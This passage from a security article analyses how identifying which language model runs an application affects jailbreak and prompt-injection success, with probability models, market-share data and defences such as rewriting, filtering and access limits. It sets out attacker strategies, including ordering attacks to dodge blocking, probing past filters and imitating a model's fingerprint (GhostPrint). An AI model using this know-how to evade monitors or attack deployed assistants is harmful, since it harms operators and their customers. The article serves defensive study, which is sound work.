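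Ramp covers more than 85,000 companies, but Inc. Russia cautions that these companies use digital financial tools more than most, and that free tools and employees' private subscriptions aren't counted. Payments also don't show what a company uses the model for, and neither do surveys of the assistants that staff use. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* puts Google's Gemini first, at 55% of American organisations in July, but an airline whose staff use Gemini may have built its help page on a different model.

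Marketplaces that pass requests on to many vendors' models count traffic directly. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic had 65.1% of spending but only 30% of tokens in July 2026 on the gateway run by the software company Vercel, because its models cost more. On OpenRouter, another marketplace, DeepSeek had 26.5% of text requests in the week of 19 October. OpenAI was third with 18.5%, the Chinese company Z.ai had 10.7% and Anthropic had 5.5%. Vercel and OpenRouter earn money from the traffic they report, and their figures cover only developers who use a marketplace. Large companies often buy from the vendor directly, and OpenRouter leaves out requests that customers keep private.

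Anthropic's share ranges from 5.5% to 65.1%, depending on the measure. An attacker targeting the airline needs the share of applications, which nobody publishes. Spending is a poor substitute. Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses on Ramp. Engineering teams, which mostly use the models to write code, account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3% in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects support teams to prefer cheaper, faster models to the flagships. Request counts may be a better guide for a help page, although they come from an unusual group of customers.

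Vendors also sell many models at once and replace them often. OpenRouter's token ranking for one week in October lists two releases of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among its top ten. Traffic to the newer release rose 382% from the previous week, while traffic to the older one fell 41%. An attacker who needs the exact version can't rely on last month's figures. The leading model family changes too. Tunguz describes the lead among open-weight models on OpenRouter passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later to models from other Chinese companies.

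### Which models people build on

Concentration is easier to measure for derivatives, because developers who publish one on Hugging Face usually name its base model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new derivatives of about 1,500 prominent open-weight models, excluding those with five downloads or fewer and copies merely repackaged to run on personal computers. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were built on Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The report uses such figures to argue for more investment in open models, but its method is public and others can repeat it.

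Hugging Face's own count also puts Qwen ahead. Its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as Llama has, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap between the two Qwen figures. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base in mid-2025 and more than 200,000 that merely carried the Qwen tag.

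These counts cover only published derivatives, so they include hobbyists' experiments but exclude any derivative that the airline keeps on its own servers. Paid use is distributed differently, with Menlo Ventures attributing 61% of American companies' spending on open-weight models to Moonshot AI's Kimi and only 3% to Qwen, according to 岳. This is probably because people download Qwen's many small models and run them on their own machines, whereas Kimi's models are so large that most customers rent them.

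Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. *JailBound* showed that jailbreaks don't always transfer well between model sizes, so an attacker who assumes an application runs Qwen still has to guess which Qwen model it uses.

### What a guess is worth

In this illustration, which uses round numbers, an attack succeeds 60% of the time on the model it was made for and 2% of the time on any other. The 60% is close to the success rate of Tan and colleagues' attack on derivatives of the right base model, and the 2% is close to that of suffixes optimised on small open-weight models when used against recent closed ones. No single attack has shown both rates.

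Suppose the attacker prepares one attack, for the most common model, and sends it once. If a is the success rate on the right model, b the rate on a wrong one and p the leader's market share, the chance of success is

p·a + (1 − p)·b

With ten equally common models, the attacker's chance of success is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%. The chance rises to 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.252, or 25.2%, if the leading model has 40% of the market, and to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.542, or 54.2%, if it has 90%.

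Now suppose the attacker first uses a tool to identify the model, then sends the attack made for the model it names. If the tool is right with probability c, the same formula applies with c in place of p. LLMmap was 95% accurate with models it had seen in training, which gives a chance of success of 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.571, or 57.1%. It was 81% accurate with models left out of training, which gives a chance of 49.0%. Neither figure depends on market shares, as long as the tool is equally accurate for every model.

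Subtracting one formula from the other gives the value of identification:

gain = (c − p)(a − b)

Identification therefore helps only if the tool's accuracy exceeds the leading model's market share. At 95% accuracy, the tool raises the attacker's chance of success by 49.3 percentage points in a market of ten equal models, 31.9 points when the leader has 40%, and 2.9 points when the leader has 90%. At 81% accuracy, it lowers that chance by 5.2 points when the leader has 90%, because always assuming the application uses the leading model would be right more often.

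The factor a − b depends on how well attacks transfer between models. If an attack succeeded 40% of the time on the wrong model instead of 2%, identification at 95% accuracy would add only 17 points even among ten equal models. The 40% rate is closer to what Tan and colleagues' attack achieved from the wrong base. For the injections that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the gain from identification against weaker models would be near zero.

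### Combining market share with a fingerprint

An attacker doesn't have to choose between the market figures and the tool. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(M_i | e) = P(e | M_i) · P(M_i) / Σ_j P(e | M_j) · P(M_j)

Here, P(M_i) is model i's market share, e is the evidence, such as the name the tool gives, and P(e | M_i) is the probability of that evidence if the application runs on model i. The sum in the denominator makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

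In the market where the leader has a 90% share, the nine other models have about 1.1% each. The tool is right 81% of the time, and its errors are spread equally over the nine wrong answers, about 2.1% each. If the tool names the leader, the posterior probability that it is right is 99.7%, because the other nine models together had only a 10% prior probability.

If the tool names one of the rare models, there are three possible explanations to compare:

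- The application runs on the named model: 0.0111 × 0.81 = 0.0090.
- It runs on the leader and the tool made a mistake: 0.9 × 0.0211 = 0.0190.
- It runs on one of the other eight: 8 × 0.0111 × 0.0211 = 0.0019.

Dividing each by their total of 0.0299 gives probabilities of 30% for the model that the tool named, 64% for the leader and 6% for the other models combined. The leader's attack succeeds 39% of the time in this situation, compared with 19% for the named model's attack. With an 81% accurate tool, the leader is the best choice whichever model the tool names, so the attacker's overall chance of success stays at 54.2%. With a 95% accurate tool, the named model becomes the better choice, because its probability is 66% and the leader's is 31%.

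In practice, a tool such as LLMmap mostly mistakes a model for one of its close relatives. If the tool reports a rare derivative of a popular model, the popular model is even more likely to be the real one than in this example. A careful attacker would use data on which models the tool mistakes for which, and would adjust the market shares to the application, since help pages in Beijing and Chicago probably use models from different suppliers.

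In a concentrated market, the attacker has fewer models to collect reference answers from, and an identification tool that names the leading model is nearly certain to be right. An attack prepared for that model also works on many other companies' applications, so the attacker can justify putting more work into it. But an attacker who knows that nearly everyone uses the same model gains little from checking which one an application uses. This matters most for indirect injections, whose author often can't question the assistant at all. In the illustration, the hotel owner who writes a hidden instruction for the most common model reaches 78 of every 1,000 assistants in the evenly divided market and 542 in the most concentrated one.

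### One attack per model

An attacker who skips identification can prepare an attack for each of the ten models and send them all in turn. One of them matches the application's model and nine don't. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.40 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.667

This beats the 57.1% from identifying the model and attacking once, and it doesn't depend on the market either, but the operator may see up to ten attacks.

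Suppose the operator blocks the attacker after 20% of failed attacks. The order of the attacks now matters, so the attacker starts with the one for the most common model. If the matching attack comes last, the attacker gets to send it only (0.98 × 0.80)⁹ ≈ 11% of the time. The table gives the overall success rates in per cent.

| Market | One attack, for the leader | Identify (95% accurate), then one attack | Ten attacks, never blocked | Ten attacks, 20% risk of a block after each failure |
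|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal models | 7.8 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 31.6 |
| Leader has 40% | 25.2 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 41.9 |
| Leader has 90% | 54.2 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 59.2 |

With detection, identifying the model is worthwhile in the evenly divided market but matters little in the most concentrated one, where the attacker usually sends the right attack first anyway. An attacker who identifies the model can also send several attacks afterwards, starting with the one most likely to work, and so can do better than 57.1%.

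The comparison so far assumes that the identification questions carry no risk of a block, but filters can flag them too. If each of LLMmap's eight questions had a 20% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the same as a failed attack, the attacker would get through all eight only 17% of the time, and the overall chance of success would fall from 57.1% to 9.6%. In the evenly divided market, identifying the model first beats trying all ten attacks only if the risk per question is below about 7%. The risk from ordinary conversation, which White and colleagues used to identify a model, would probably be lower than that.

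Both calculations assume that a blocked attacker cannot return. On a help page that requires no account, the attacker may be able to return from another network address, which favours trying every attack. On a service that requires a verified account or a payment, a blocked attacker may have to verify another account or pay again. Preparing ten attacks also takes ten times the work of preparing one, and some of the ten models may be closed, so the attacker can practise on them only where their vendors can monitor the attempts.

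### The argument about monoculture

Security researchers had the same dispute about operating systems. In 2003, Daniel Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which warned about the dominance of Microsoft's software. They borrowed the term monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. When most computers run the same operating system, they share its flaws, and a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread through nearly all of them before anyone can respond. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to encourage diversity and proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. Their publisher was a trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft, so this argument, like the market figures, came from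 people with an interest in it.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They warned that a foundation model, a general model that others adapt to many tasks, is a single point of failure for every application built on it because they can all inherit its flaws. An attacker who tampers with the model's training data, or finds an input that misleads it, may be able to affect applications made by unrelated developers. Tan and colleagues later found evidence of this inheritance in their experiments with derivatives.

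The comparison with Windows has limits. A jailbreak doesn't spread by itself from the airline's assistant to a bank's, although an injection that makes an agent send messages could. Companies with the same model also have different system prompts, filters and tools, which gives them some diversity that identical computers lacked. The vendor of a closed model can correct a flaw on its own servers for every customer at once, while the owner of each Windows computer had to install the patch. Nobody can do this for the derivatives of an open-weight model. If Alibaba releases a more resistant Qwen, every company with a derivative of the old version has to repeat its training on the new one or remain exposed.

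Bommasani and colleagues also gave the main reply to their own warning, which is that applications can inherit a foundation model's strengths as well as its flaws. The developer of a widely used model can therefore protect all the applications built on it in one place. Defending a model against jailbreaks and injections takes money, specialists and constant testing, and a few large vendors may manage it better than a hundred small ones. Based on the figures from Gray Swan's competition, moving every application to Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, would prevent more attacks than spreading applications evenly across all 13.

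Suppose, in the illustration, that the leader has 90% of the market, the nine minor models are as weak as before, and the attacker can't identify which model an application uses. The market is then as safe as one with ten equally common weak models, where attacks succeed 7.8% of the time, only if an attack made for the leader succeeds no more than about 8% of the time instead of 60%. The leader has to be this much stronger because diversity protects well against an attacker who has to guess.

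If the attacker can identify the model 95% of the time, the evenly divided market no longer offers that protection, and attacks succeed 57.1% of the time there. The concentrated market is then safer as soon as its leader is even moderately harder to attack than the models it replaced. If an attack made for the leader succeeded 30% of the time instead of 60%, for example, and the attacker identified the model with the same accuracy, the overall rate would be

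0.95 × (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60) + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.315

Accurate fingerprinting therefore weakens the case for model diversity, at least for attacks aimed at one application at a time. The case remains strong when an attacker, like the hotel owner, publishes one injection and waits for any assistant to read it, because that attacker never learns which model the assistant uses.

The reply also assumes that a model stays hard to attack after it becomes the market leader. Participants in Gray Swan's competition spread their effort over 13 models, whereas a model with most of the market would attract far more attempts. Successful attacks on it would also be more useful, because they tend to work on weaker models.

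Companies also don't all buy the best-defended model. If customer-support teams choose the cheapest adequate one, as Kharazian expects, many help pages could end up running on the same model, built for speed and low price. Those pages would then share weaknesses, as Geer and colleagues feared, without the strong defences that are supposed to make up for them.

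## What defenders can do

The airline can make its model harder to identify, make attacks prepared elsewhere less likely to work on its assistant, or limit the harm when an attack succeeds. In most published tests, the first approach slowed attackers who used a ready-made tool but did little against those who adapted.

### Blocking the questions

The airline could refuse LLMmap's eight published questions, but an attacker can rephrase them or train the tool on other questions of the same kind. Pasquini and colleagues therefore tested a defence that inspects the answers. It flags any answer that names the model or its vendor, or contains a typical refusal phrase. This covers questions about identity and dangerous requests, which are the most useful for identifying a model. The application then replaces the flagged answer with a fixed sentence declining to answer or with a reply from another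 model chosen at random.

Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model worked better because it gave the tool false evidence, while the fixed sentence only withheld evidence. Either version can disrupt normal service. If the airline's model came from Google, for example, the rule would also apply to an answer about adding a flight to Google Calendar. A randomly chosen model might also comply with a dangerous request that the airline's own model had refused.

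The researchers then replaced the two blocked kinds of question with others and got about the same accuracy as with the original eight. They also drew three sets of 30 questions at random from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions such as summarising a paragraph or finding synonyms. A general-purpose chatbot can't refuse such requests without becoming useless, and LLMmap reached about 90% accuracy using all 30 questions in a set.

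An airline's chatbot could refuse off-topic questions meant to identify its model, but this doesn't stop AdaptPrint, which writes questions about the application's own subject. Li and colleagues report that an off-topic filter rejected only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions, while Prompt Guard and OpenAI's jailbreak detector flagged none of 48. A filter on the application's answers flagged about 1% of them, mostly for medical or fitness advice.

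Pasquini and colleagues think it unlikely that any practical defence can fully hide a model. Programmers could in principle make all operating systems respond alike to the unusual messages Nmap sends, because those responses have nothing to do with the systems' normal use. But people use a language model for its answers, so disguising them would change the product.

That argument is weaker for an application that returns very little text, such as a single category or a yes or no, but even short answers can reveal the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell five chat models apart, and it was right about half the time from the first token alone. Telling models how to write also gave little protection. In a test with four open-weight models, asking for at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for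 plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

### Rewriting the answers

Kurian and colleagues put a second language model between the application's model and the user, to reword each answer so that it keeps its meaning but loses traces of the model that wrote it. They tried seven versions of the rewriting instructions on nine small open-weight models and ran LLMmap 20 times on each model for every version. For each run, they picked the rewriting model at random from the other eight.

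They measured quality by cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of the original and rewritten answers and is close to 1 when the texts mean much the same. They ranked the instructions by

Score = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · (1 − A)

where S is the average similarity and A is the share of runs in which LLMmap named the right model.

Rewriting reduced LLMmap's accuracy from 99% to between 24% and 47%, depending on the instructions, while similarity stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. The best instructions gave 24.4% accuracy, a similarity of 0.956 and a score of 0.86. Accuracy still varied by model, from 5% to 45%.

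High similarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the rewriting model changed a baggage limit from 23 to 32 kilograms, the embedding would probably stay almost the same. Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that the defence loses the original wording, which matters when the answer is a program or a clause from a contract. Every answer also has to pass through two models, which adds cost and delay.

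An attacker can also repeat the test. With the best instructions, LLMmap named the true model in 24% of runs and the rewriting model in 17%. Because the rewriting model changed at random, that 17% was spread over eight models, or roughly 2% each. Kurian and colleagues accept that such a pattern could reveal the true model over many tests.

They used a classifier trained on unaltered answers, but an attacker who suspects rewriting can train one on rewritten answers. Sun and colleagues did this to find out whether models differ in more than their choice of words. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the five chat models' answers, then trained and tested the classifier on the results. Accuracy fell from about 97% to 91% after paraphrasing, 92% after translation into Chinese, and 58% after summarising each answer in one paragraph, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. Summarising hides the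 most because it removes detail, which customers may need.

This attacker had an advantage because the same model rewrote both the training and test answers. Nobody seems to have tested a retrained classifier against a rewriting model that changes at random, which would be a fairer test of Kurian and colleagues' defence.

### Imitating another model

Training can go further than rewriting by giving a model some of another model's traits. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, which suggests that each had taken on traits of the model it learned from.

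*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) presents GhostPrint, a method for imitating another model's fingerprint. It studies a fraud in which a reseller charges for a large model but serves a small one trained to pass the customer's checks. The reseller knows how the customer checks the model and what type of questions they ask, but not the exact questions.

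GhostPrint first collects the large model's answers to questions of that type and trains the small model to reproduce both the answers and the large model's probabilities for each next word. It then builds its own version of the customer's classifier. The small model writes several answers to each question, and GhostPrint trains it further on the answer that this classifier most readily attributes to the large model. GhostPrint uses LoRA to keep the compute needed for training low.

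The table shows the percentage of cases in which two identification tools mistook the small model for the one it imitated. The second tool is Sun and colleagues' classifier, which here gave only yes-or-no answers.

| Small model and the model it imitated | LLMmap, before | LLMmap, after | Sun and colleagues' classifier, before | Sun and colleagues' classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B as Gemma-1.1-7B | 12.0 | 95.0 | 7.2 | 58.5 |
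| Qwen2-1.5B as Qwen2-7B | 4.0 | 76.0 | 7.4 | 71.3 |
| Phi-3-mini as Phi-3-medium | 6.0 | 80.0 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B as Qwen2-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B as Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 96.7 |

LLMmap recognised the real Gemma-1.1-7B 92% of the time, so the imitation passed more often than the original. The small model was still less capable than the large one. It scored 38% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both before and after the training, while the real 7B model scored 59%. GhostPrint almost never worked against LLMmap when the two models came from different families. Imitations within a family passed less often, 23 to 60% of the time, on a third test, which compares the distribution of a service's answers with that of a reference copy.

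Zhang and colleagues also explain why a checker's choice of questions matters. For a single layer of the network, they prove that the best possible adapter (the parameters that LoRA adds) leaves an average error of at most

E[ ‖Wx − Ŵx‖² ] ≤ ‖R‖² · Σ_{i>r} λ_i

x is the numerical representation of a question, W is the large model's parameters, Ŵ is the small model's parameters with the adapter, and R is the difference between the two models before the training. The λ_i, in decreasing order, measure how much the questions vary in each direction. The adapter can correct r directions, so the error comes only from variation in the others. If the questions are much alike, those other directions contain almost no variation, and the imitation can be nearly perfect. The small model can therefore imitate the large one more easily on a short, published list of questions like LLMmap's than on a large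 and varied set of everyday questions.

An operator could use the same method for defence. If the attacker mistook the airline's model for another one, they would prepare attacks for the wrong target. No one seems to have tried this, and the results above suggest two obstacles. Imitation worked against LLMmap only within a family, so the attacker would still learn the family. The airline's model could also acquire the weaknesses of the model it imitates. Angell and colleagues found that training one model on another's answers made jailbreaks transfer better between the two, so an attack prepared for the imitated model might also work on the airline's.

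### Making prepared attacks fail

If the attacker identifies the model anyway, the airline can try to make its assistant differ from the attacker's copy. Further training only partly achieves this, since most of the jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues prepared on base models still worked afterwards. Their method of secretly rearranging the base model's parameters was much more effective, but only an operator that trains its own derivative can use it.

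Defenders can also avoid giving attackers a fixed target. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a moving-target defence. The service either picks one of several models at random for each message or keeps changing a single model's parameters or internal representations.

Using the rates from the market illustration, suppose that an attack succeeds 60% of the time on the model it was made for and 2% on any other. If the airline chooses at random among three models, an attack made for one of them succeeds with probability

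(1/3) × 0.60 + (2/3) × 0.02 ≈ 0.21

This is about a third of the rate against a single known model. But the attacker can resend the message and may reach a different model, so after five independent tries the chance that at least one works is about 70%. If the attack succeeded 40% of the time on the wrong models, the first try would succeed 47% of the time. The airline also has to keep all three models well defended, because customers and attackers will regularly reach the weakest one.

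*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak made for Llama-3-70B-Instruct that also worked on OPT-125m, an older model several hundred times smaller. The paper investigates whether defenders can use this transfer by first running a prompt through a small model, which takes little compute, and checking its answer for signs of a jailbreak before the prompt reaches the large model.

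Random selection should also make the model harder to identify, since each of LLMmap's eight answers might come from a different model. No one seems to have published a test of this.

Operators can also change models often, so that earlier identifications and prepared attacks go out of date. Mu and colleagues found that jailbreaks prepared on other models worked less well on newer releases. But changing models is probably more expensive for the airline than for the attacker, because the airline has to test every new model with its prompts, documents and tools, while Li and colleagues estimate that AdaptPrint's queries cost about $0.044 per application.

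### Defences that hold when the attacker knows the model

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher's design tends to leak because many people share it, and replacing it is expensive, whereas a key belongs to one user, who can change it at any time.

A model's name is more like the design than the key. Many companies share it, and changing it means changing the model. It is also easy to guess. The uncertainty about which model an application runs on, in bits, is

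H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is model i's market share. With ten equally common models, the name is worth 3.3 bits. It is worth 2.9 bits if the leader has 40% of the market and the rest is evenly divided, and 0.8 bits if the leader has 90%. A random four-digit PIN is worth 13.3 bits, and banks still block a card after a few wrong attempts.

The airline's stronger defences work the same way whether or not the attacker knows the model's name. One is a separate filter, which the attacker's copy of the model lacks. If the filter is a public one such as Prompt Guard, though, the attacker can download it too and rehearse against both. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on identifying the filter behind a service. The airline can instead train a filter on its own traffic and keep it private. The filter's secret parameters then work like a key, because only the airline has them and it can change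 them by retraining. The attacker can test against this filter only by sending messages to the airline, so the failed attempts appear in its logs again.

A filter makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that its detector reduced the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in its comparison, from 60% to 29% on Qwen2.5. It also reports good results against attackers who adapted to the detector, which is a harder test than replaying known jailbreaks. At a 29% success rate, an attacker who can try several times would probably still succeed.

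Knowledge of the model can help operators too. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) studied a simple defence in which each prompt includes an example of an attack and a refusal. The researchers chose the best example for each of 23 models, then tried these examples on other models, including those that behaved most similarly. They conclude that testing a few well-chosen models can greatly reduce the work of defending many. An airline that knows which tested models behave like its own could start with a defence that works on them.

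The airline can also limit what the model reads and does. If the booking system accepts changes only to the logged-in customer's own bookings, a customer can't use the assistant to cancel a stranger's flight, however they trick it. The airline can let the assistant search only the airline's own documents, which keeps out the hotel owner's page. It can require customers to confirm payments on a form that the model can't fill in. It can also keep passwords out of the system prompt and remove names from transcripts before training on them, so that a successful extraction reveals less.

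These rules belong in ordinary software, because a model may ignore a rule in its prompt. But they make the assistant less useful. An assistant that can't read outside pages can't recommend hotels, and customers may tire of confirming every step.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy notes that current measures don't fully protect against prompt injection and suggests that designers assume it can happen whenever a model reads untrusted text. It mentions using several models with different permissions, and letting a model reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, recommends in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) that operators give a model only the access it needs and have a person approve high-risk actions. It also warns against treating the system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control.

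Monitoring can warn the airline that someone may be preparing an attack. Few customers ask an airline's assistant about its training data, and ordinary filters flagged three or four of LLMmap's eight questions. But real probes are probably rare. If one visitor in 10,000 were probing and a filter caught all of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, the airline would see about 100 false alarms for each real probe, so it would do better to watch or slow down flagged visitors than to ban them. Monitoring misses attackers who identify the model from ordinary conversation, so the filter and the access limits shouldn't depend on it.

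### Whether to name the model

One defence listed in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks and defences, is to limit the technical information that an organisation publishes about the AI in its products. Li and colleagues give other reasons why companies don't name their models, including the freedom to upgrade or customise them without notice.

The argument for secrecy is that it requires almost nothing of the operator and makes the attacker do extra work. This argument is strongest when attackers can't question the system, for example when an agent inside a company sorts incoming email. An outsider can send that agent an injection but may never see a reply. In the market illustration, publishing the model's name would raise this attacker's chance of success by (1 − p)(a − b), as much as an identification tool that is always right. That is 52 percentage points if ten models have equal market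 shares, 35 points if the leader has 40% of the market and 6 points if it has 90%.

Keeping the model's name secret is worth less on a public help page, because the attacker can use an identification tool. Publishing the name would add 2.9 points for an attacker whose tool is right 95% of the time and 11 points for one whose tool is right 81% of the time. These figures depend on the illustration's assumption that attacks rarely transfer to other models, and nobody seems to have measured the real effect. An experiment could measure it by giving the name to some attackers, withholding it from others, and comparing their results on the same applications.

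Li and colleagues point out that disclosing a model's name lets users judge what a service can do and whether its price is fair. GhostPrint shows how a dishonest seller could abuse a customer's trust, and researchers who test a model through a reseller could publish results for the wrong one. A model's owner may need to know whether a service breaks the model's licence, for instance by using a non-commercial model in a paid product. If someone finds a serious weakness in a model, business customers who know which model an operator uses can also tell whether they are affected.

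Identifying models can also help fraud investigators. White and colleagues developed their identification method partly for scams run by chatbots. An investigator who knows which model is behind a scam can contact its provider, which may have records of the scammer's account. Finding that two chatbots use the same system prompt could link separate scams to one criminal group.

A scammer won't publish the model's name, so disclosure rules do little for these investigators, who need models to remain identifiable. An airline can keep the name off its help page without affecting any investigation, but if rewriting or imitation became a standard feature of model services, it would hide the scammer's model just as well as the airline's.

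Auditors face the reverse problem. Zhang and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to audits. They argue that an audit is credible only if others can examine its method, so a dishonest provider will know the method too. Their mathematical result suggests that auditors should draw new and varied questions for each audit, even if they publish how they choose them.

An operator can also disclose the model's name only to certain people, such as business customers and auditors under a confidentiality agreement. This would keep the name from the email agent's attacker while letting the people who pay for the service check it. It doesn't help a passenger who wants to know which model is answering. Some operators must disclose the name publicly, under China's rules for public AI services or the Kimi K2.5 licence for high-earning products, so they need defences that work when everyone knows the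 model.
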